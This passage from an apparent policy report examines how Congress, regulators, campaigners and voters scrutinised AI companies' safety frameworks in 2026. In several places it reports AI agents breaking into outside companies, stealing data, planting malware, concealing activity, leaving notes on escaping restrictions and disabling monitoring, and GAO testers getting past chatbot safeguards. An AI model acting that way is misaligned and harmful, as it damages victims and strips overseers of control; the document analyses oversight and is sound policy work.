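Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. The witnesses included three people who had spent years studying the risks: Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. His organisation had first proposed the frameworks, so he was well placed to answer the senators' questions about them.

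Press accounts suggest that speakers at the hearing mostly discussed topics other than safety frameworks. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Two senators worried that restrictions would help China, but Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. That information would make it much easier to check whether a company is following its framework. Krishnan also reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

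Hawley's main interest had become liability. In his September letter he had cited the researchers' warnings about extinction, but at the hearing he said he didn't know whether they were right. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He also rejected proposals that he said would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them help write the regulations. The coordination between competitors that Amodei had asked for could easily face the same objection.

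Hawley planned a liability law that would hold companies responsible for designing agents recklessly, which might make frameworks more important in court. A plaintiff could use a framework to show that a company knew of a danger and had promised a precaution. But California's rules already gave companies a reason to promise less, and this law could give them another.

OpenAI's deadline to answer Hawley's questions passed the day after the hearing, but by early December neither he nor the company appears to have made a reply public. Democrats won the Senate in the midterm elections (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*), so Hawley would lose his chairmanship in January. His successor could continue the investigation or quietly let it end.

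Maggie Hassan, the Democrat due to lead the full committee, promised that one of its first hearings would cover AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She had also requested covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, in less than 12 hours each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack.

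This was a direct official test of whether safeguards worked, but it did little to show whether any one company had kept its promises. The investigators ran too few trials to compare the platforms and did not identify them in the detailed findings. A company could also argue that some of the answers fell outside the risks its framework covers. For instance, one of the two scenarios involved an explosive device, while Anthropic's strictest filters target a narrow class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

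The House subcommittee that had asked for a briefing in July scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for 10 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists witnesses from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, but none from an AI developer. OpenAI did take part in a discussion of catastrophic risk at an industry event on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*), which may be useful, but the moderator of such a discussion can't demand documents as Congress can.

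### What caused the attention

Amodei's essay came 53 days after OpenAI's admission in July, and the midterms followed less than two months later. Because so many possible causes came so close together, the order of events can rule out some explanations but can't establish which of the others is right.

Some official scrutiny began before these incidents and warnings. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Government Accountability Office ran its covert tests in the spring. Neither the investigation nor the tests can have been a reaction to Coxon or to Hugging Face, though both may have received more attention because of them.

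Amodei's essay cannot have prompted the September letters either, because the senators sent them before it was published. It may have influenced the hearing, at least by giving Hawley something to argue against.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to assess. Hawley wrote one day later and cited the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, so they clearly affected how he presented the investigation. But his six-page letter relied heavily on the August reports, and his staff may have been working on it before Coxon said anything. Blumenthal's letter of the same date does not mention Coxon. He had recent press reports about the limits on the audit to draw on, and he quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

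Insiders also contributed less visibly, as sources for news reports. Reuters, citing people familiar with OpenAI's work, reported that agents had left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions and that earlier tests had disconnected monitoring systems. The attorneys general and Casar used this reporting in August, and Casar asked about both claims. Investigators can check a specific failure that a source discloses, whereas a warning that AI may kill everyone mostly gives them a reason to want new laws.

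Earlier warnings came without a comparable incident. In 2024, after public disputes over OpenAI's treatment of departing employees, senators asked the company how it monitored released models and how large a risk had to be for it to be likely to notice. The letter from Senator Schatz's office was a serious inquiry into safety practices, but it involved far fewer lawmakers. At an earlier hearing with AI insiders, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Blumenthal was already promoting licences for developers, an independent oversight body and legal liability. Much of what senators demanded in September 2026 had therefore been proposed some time before, as Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict.

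The 2024 warnings came without a major incident, the August 2026 incident came before Coxon's resignation, and by September there had been both an incident and a warning. The response was broadest in September, which suggests that the break-in made Coxon's warning more believable and that his warning made the break-in seem more important. But Astra had also just gone on sale, Hubinger had supported Coxon while still working at Anthropic, and the election was two months away, so a single comparison can't separate these influences.

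The election probably mattered, since it gave politicians more reason to take a public position on a subject that worried voters. But it doesn't explain everything, because none of the three senators who wrote to OpenAI that week was up for election in November, and official interest continued afterwards. Opposing a data centre would also have won more votes than asking about agents' activity logs.

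Anthropic's incidents are a better comparison because they became public at almost the same time, under the same political conditions. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield report that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Nobody noticed at the time. Yet none of the five letters to OpenAI mentions these incidents, and the main press reports describe no similar set of demands to Anthropic.

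Public worry and the approaching election therefore can't explain why officials focused on OpenAI. Its incident was much larger than Anthropic's, its agents had worked together and concealed their activity, and the company they attacked had raised the alarm. Anthropic found its cases by searching its records and then announced them. Officials may be slower to pursue a company that reports itself, which would at least give developers a reason to disclose incidents.

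Casar sent the two letters that name a safety framework on 10 August and 2 September, before Coxon resigned. In the weeks after the resignation, senators and evening news programmes discussed extinction and many more politicians became involved, but there is little sign that questions about compliance became more common. That could change if Hawley's document requests produce records of how OpenAI classified its models. So far, the best questions about the framework have drawn on a specific failure and a complaint that specialists had already worked out, and they came before fear of catastrophe peaked.

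## Whether advocacy campaigns bring scrutiny

In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. The group had found a possible violation and got OpenAI to respond without an incident to add pressure, but few people paid attention. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress raised the same complaint in their sharpest question to OpenAI.

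Some campaigners who target AI companies want a company to keep a promise it has already made. Others grade the companies, and others want new rules or slower development. Holding a company to its promises or grading it fairly requires reading what it has written, but anyone can ask for slower development without knowing that safety frameworks exist.

### Asking a company to keep its word

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

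The activist group PauseAI UK took up the complaint, and its members emailed their MPs. On 29 August it published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its pledges and asked it to clarify its commitment. TIME reported the letter first, and Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign's page, PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), gives a count of 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated such commitments as optional.

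The letter led Google to tell TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it. Google had earlier left a press question about government testing unanswered. But the signatories raised the issue nearly five months after Fortune did, and Google had published its report by then, so their complaint was about the delay. Less than six months after the letter, Nathan Calvin of Encode asked Google much the same question about Deep Think.

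The pledges in the letter came from the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, not from Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling and colleagues found no promise to publish results in the framework, so campaigners who relied on it alone would have had a weaker case.

The Midas Project relied on the framework, and it could also point to SB 53, which, according to Fortune, prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI responded by defending its reading of the text, a more direct answer than 29 members of Congress got six months later. A company probably has more reason to rebut a specific accusation of breaking the law than to answer a long list of questions from politicians who can't compel it to reply.

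In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a campaigner in Hawaii asks a court for a pause until OpenAI carries out measures that the company itself has called necessary, including its published safety framework and an abandoned commitment to devote 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research. The plaintiff argues that releasing ever more capable models without adequate safety measures is a public nuisance, a theory that California's attorney general also uses in his lawsuit. This is about as direct a demand for compliance as anyone has made, but a court would first have to accept that a voluntary document bears on what the law requires.

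### Giving companies grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades AI companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI as capable as people. Google DeepMind replied that the assessment left out some of its safety work.

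Grades are useful to campaigners because a reporter can explain a C+ in one sentence, readers can compare it with a competitor's, and a new edition gives the press a reason to return to the subject. But a grade averages many things, so it is hard to connect with any particular promise. This makes a low grade easier to deflect than an accusation that a company left out a safeguard, which the company has to confirm or deny. A company with a D can reply that the graders overlooked something, which is usually true. It can also dismiss the graders as opponents more easily because the institute supports a pause.

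### Asking for a slower pace

The biggest campaign of 2026 came from employees of leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". About 1,200 people signed.

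The AI company employees addressed their letter to the government, not their employers, and the employers had little to defend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed about potentially pacing development, Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" and Meta declined to comment. Google said it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

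The letter's wording helped attract so many signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign the same text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools for slowing down should take.

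The employees explained that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had made a similar argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. But OpenAI's framework still contained an instruction to halt at the Critical level. OpenAI's employees could have used the letter to ask whether the company intended to follow that instruction, which became an urgent question within two weeks because of Astra.

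On 4 September, three state legislators who had written their states' AI safety laws made a more specific demand. KTVU reported that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which independent outsiders would verify. They called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot" and did not want the agreement to replace legislation. KTVU's report includes no reply from any company.

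About a week later, Amodei and Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The arrangement resembles the verification the legislators wanted, but Jacob Coxon's resignation and the August reports on the break-in are at least as likely to have prompted it.

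A pact to limit the pace of AI development carries more legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. State legislators cannot grant an exemption from federal law, and Senator Hawley had objected to giving AI companies one. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. That is true of using outside evaluators but less clearly true of agreeing to a joint limit on pace.

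Companies can also gain from the rules they endorse. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack, one expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. A company's endorsement of new rules is therefore weak evidence that a campaign has pressured it.

### Which messages move people

Most campaigners cannot sign up a thousand AI researchers, so they have to persuade the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to do this, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike any they have experienced. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they are looking for a message that works.

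An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages to find out which would make people more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

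This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, which fits the way Trippenbach and colleagues describe their results, the score of message $m$ is

$$s_m=\frac{B_m-W_m}{N_m}$$

where $B_m$ is the number of times people picked it as the best, $W_m$ the number of times they picked it as the worst, and $N_m$ the number of times they saw it. In this survey $N_m$ was about 3,500. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

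Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk had the lowest average and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme averaged zero.

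A campaigner can use these scores to choose a message, but not to estimate how many people it would persuade. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores across all 18 must average about zero. Some messages would score above zero and others below it even if all of them, or none of them, were persuasive. The survey also had no control group of people who saw no message, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed anything.

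Even the choice is less clear than it looks. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The survey also took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, after which a warning about AI escaping human control may have seemed less abstract.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect that concern about jobs and children will make AI more important to voters, who will then demand measures that also reduce the larger risks. They did not test whether voters would demand such measures. Their best evidence is that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. But a parent who searches for rules after such a story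 probably wants to protect children from chatbots, which AI companies' safety frameworks barely address.

The theme closest to the frameworks was weapons of mass destruction, not existential risk. Most frameworks have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so a campaigner could use this moderately successful message and still draw attention to a harm the companies have promised to prevent.

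### What the advocates' polls add

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of advanced AI, has tested whether anger about data centres can turn into support for safety rules. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no rules for its AI, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the other option was a data centre with guardrails, which 47% chose.

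This suggests that some opponents of data centres would accept safety rules instead. However, the institute's guardrails included retraining for workers, transparency rules and security standards as well as protection against extreme risks, so a voter who cared only about jobs had a reason to choose them. The result shows that opposition to data centres and support for AI safety can share a slogan, which is useful in an election, but not that voters want companies to reveal how they set a capability threshold.

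The institute's other questions are more openly slanted towards its cause. In January and February 2026 it polled 2,830 likely voters in ten contested House districts and 3,969 in eight states, most of them with competitive Senate races. *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of each group preferred guardrails to no regulation. Hardly anyone defends having no regulation at all, so the comparison favours guardrails. In June the institute asked a more informative question, whether voters preferred standards led by the government or by companies, and they chose the government by 62% to 24%. Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring opinion of the safety frameworks, though respondents may have had no particular document in mind.

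### Money in the midterms

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, they compare as follows:

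| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

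The totals depend on how spending is counted. Stan cites a tracker's count of $79 million spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. Anthropic's support for Public First is less direct than the table suggests. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, while Amodei gave $1 million himself.

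Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but mostly in safe seats, so its record does not show that it had much influence. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. A group closely linked to Leading the Future took a risk by backing Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she lost. Estimates of the AI money behind her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that had results, though most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies.

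The network's clearest success was the defeat of Bores, who had written New York's law on safety frameworks, but the winner of the primary, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Bores's view that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. Few outside campaigners had managed to make an executive face consequences for his politics.

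Leading the Future's main argument against state rules is about leadership in AI. Its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of an "enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. One national law would be simpler for companies, but Congress had not passed one. Overriding the state laws without a replacement would make the frameworks voluntary again in the United States. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states regulate it until Congress acted.

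Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused the network of also trying to frighten lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". The network's success is doubtful. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. It can still be effective in Congress, where blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

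The most important result for the frameworks may be that Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's support. He wrote SB 53 and knows what was cut from it before it became law. Most of the winning candidates had talked about issues other than the frameworks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute many of the Democratic victories partly to voters' unease about data centres, and none of the campaign messages they describe mentions a company's framework.

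### What campaigners had ready when the incident came

Birkland's theory suggests that a campaign with little effect in a quiet year may still be useful if its demand is ready when something goes wrong. The best example is The Midas Project's complaint, which Representative Casar took up after the break-in. His staff might have found the issue on their own, but only by reading the framework and the system card closely.

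Advocates of a slower pace had also made their case before the break-in. Metz and Ghaffary note that Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work. After the break-in, this idea gained much more support than The Midas Project's complaint. More than a thousand employees backed it within a week of OpenAI's admission, and three chief executives had backed it by mid-September. Companies could also support it without admitting fault, because it didn't address anything they had already done.

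The break-in also brought together people who had distrusted each other. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August politicians were mostly talking about data centres, and general hostility to AI then "collided" with new worries about groups of AI agents that nobody controlled. Many on the left had seen AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies, and some of the researchers had hesitated to work with populists such as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the order of events, since years of campaigning about the risk of extinction had not produced such an alliance before the break-in.

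An alliance this broad will agree more easily on a slower pace or a ban on data centres than on what a sentence about long-range autonomy means. Compliance questions need someone with the patience to write them and the power to get them answered. The Midas Project had the patience in 2026, but Casar was in the minority and could not compel answers. His party has won the House, so its committees can issue subpoenas from January. Senator Ed Markey has promised that technology executives will have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper.

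## What scrutiny does to the frameworks and whether it lasts

The subpoenas that Democrats have promised could show whether companies followed their safety frameworks. Companies might respond by keeping their promises more carefully or by making fewer of them. Two earlier disputes were followed by different changes to the frameworks. After the dispute over Deep Think, Google DeepMind clarified when it reassesses a model. xAI dropped its limit on lying after one of its models exceeded it. Nobody has shown that critics caused either change.

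### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP dropped the company's commitment to pause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed the new version for GovAI, point out that this commitment had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have had to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

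Before version 3 of its framework, Anthropic planned for strong safeguards on future models and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards but loosened several plans for more capable models. It turned its plan for security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also raised the threshold for automated AI research. Previously, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under version 3, the threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year, and the written case is only a recommendation.

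Williams and Freund also noticed that references to cyber operations had disappeared without explanation. The change was easy to miss because Anthropic had never made cyber operations a formal risk category, only a subject of "active assessment". Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the British government's simulated network attack.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "no hard commitments". If it decides to proceed partly because a model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. An outside party also checks each year whether the company has followed the RSP's main procedures.

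The press noticed the loss of the pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, ran an article called *The end of voluntary pauses*. People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject, argued about the revision in detail. One wrote that the weakening "was expected to happen" and objected more to Holden Karnofsky's attitude to regulation, which they saw as shirking responsibility.

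No official appears to have publicly questioned Anthropic about the change, in February or in the letters that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI's reviewers believe that if Anthropic had deployed a model without adequate safeguards while the promise stood, it would have faced significant public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. Anthropic never faced that risk because it withdrew the promise before it applied. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company faces much milder consequences for withdrawing a commitment openly and early than for breaking it.

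### Whether loosening a promise is dishonourable

Karnofsky thinks the wrong kind of scrutiny makes frameworks worse. He had always seen the first RSP as a draft that Anthropic would improve with experience, and it frustrated him that people treated it as a "sacred cow". If he had expected them to regard any loosening as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious version. By this reasoning, critics who punish every retreat may make retreats rarer, but they will also lead companies to make less ambitious commitments.

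Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise can misdirect effort. Anthropic concentrated on protecting its model weights because the RSP required it, and he worries that this led the company to neglect less glamorous parts of security. When employees find a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its wording without doing much for safety. He expects Anthropic to be more honest in its Risk Reports because finding a high risk no longer forces it to pause.

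California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports his worry about honesty. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company whose disclosures are cited in a legal complaint may publish fewer of them, as Nike once decided to do. A legal duty to report such problems would weaken the incentive to withhold them.

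Many of Karnofsky's critics expect companies to do the wrong thing under pressure and want them to bind themselves in advance. They think a commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it. If Anthropic can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient, outsiders learn what the company currently intends but can't rely on it to keep the rule. Such a promise is close to a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and a company under commercial pressure is not impartial when making that forecast.

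Karnofsky replies that revising the RSP was far from easy, since he pushed for version 3 for about a year. He wants some friction, but less than he faced, and would like outsiders to judge changes only on their merits.

Outsiders often can't judge the merits, however, because they haven't seen the evidence or the alternatives the company considered. Zhu's study of revisions also found that companies leave many changes out of their announcements. Outsiders therefore have good reason to start out suspicious of a loosening and let the company try to persuade them. Karnofsky is right that they should then listen to the explanation. But the year of friction he describes came from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't assume that colleagues at another company would resist as much.

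Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

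They are still concerned that other developers will use version 3 as an excuse to promise less without adopting Risk Reports or a roadmap. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or funding for its roadmap goals, or require its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. These promises are modest compared with a pause, but an auditor could verify them quickly, and the company would have little reason to abandon them in a crisis.

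Karnofsky concedes that nothing in version 3 of the RSP forces a company to write a good Risk Report. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, and companies with worse reports to feel pressure to improve. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how concerned people are about AI risk in general. The new RSP therefore depends on outside attention at least as much as the old one did.

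### The accord and the outside evaluators

That attention came in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counted four layers of oversight and reported that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding.

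Trump called the accord "almost a constitution". According to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted with a policy that amounted to not regulating AI. A week after the signing, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced a still-secret federal regulatory plan, as Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

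The accord had no dates for these steps until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on the ones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

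OpenAI had already begun to let in outside evaluators, as Sam Altman had promised in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements with four organisations that OpenAI announced in the week California sued it. Depending on the work, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), and may question the researchers responsible.

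Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. The four groups' work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds.

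In the statement ITPro quotes, OpenAI said only that the work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro overstates this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. More than two weeks before signing the accord, OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators. The timing makes pressure a likely explanation, but it could have come from the break-in, OpenAI's own employees, Congress or California.

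### What Congress was considering

Congress moved more slowly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Reuters reported that month on Senate talks about a duty of care, under which a company can be liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions. But by 16 September there was essentially no time left to act before the midterms, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of the day Trump signed the accord.

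The election revived the subject. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, three bills on frontier AI were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

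The table compares these bills with the two voluntary arrangements, using the accounts by CNA, ITPro and Hashim and colleagues:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check | What they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | External auditor and board committee | Model safety and compliance with the accord |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Agreements with four organisations | Apollo, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Alignment, monitoring and some safeguards |
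| SAFE AI Act | Draft with one Republican sponsor | Government staff inside the companies | Federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill by a Democrat | Independent organisations | Whether a model should get a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill by a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

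Other politicians want to go further. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence). Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Lawmakers had not agreed on what to include in a final bill or whether it should override state laws, though none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

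Members of Congress had not agreed on who should write AI legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI, but Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* also quotes Cruz as hoping that both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdiction. On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea.

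Democrats would also have trouble finding enough votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with those the White House made in March, which covered children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. These have little to do with the companies' safety frameworks.

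### Whether these measures use the frameworks

A company's compliance with its safety framework is easier to check if someone with access to the company compares its conduct with the text. None of the autumn's measures clearly requires that comparison. Under the accord, the board committee reviews compliance with the accord itself, so a company could pass that review and still break a promise in its framework, unless it writes the framework into its minimum standards.

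OpenAI's evaluators could still supply much of the missing evidence. METR's work on monitoring could show how closely OpenAI watches a model inside the company, which outsiders could not establish for GPT-5.3-Codex. Others could then compare METR's findings with the Preparedness Framework.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set its own safety standards, and a company's framework would matter mainly where it promised more. Licences under the MONITOR Act would probably have the same effect. Sanders's ban would bypass the frameworks altogether. A good public standard would probably be better than one each company writes for itself, so this isn't a criticism of the proposals.

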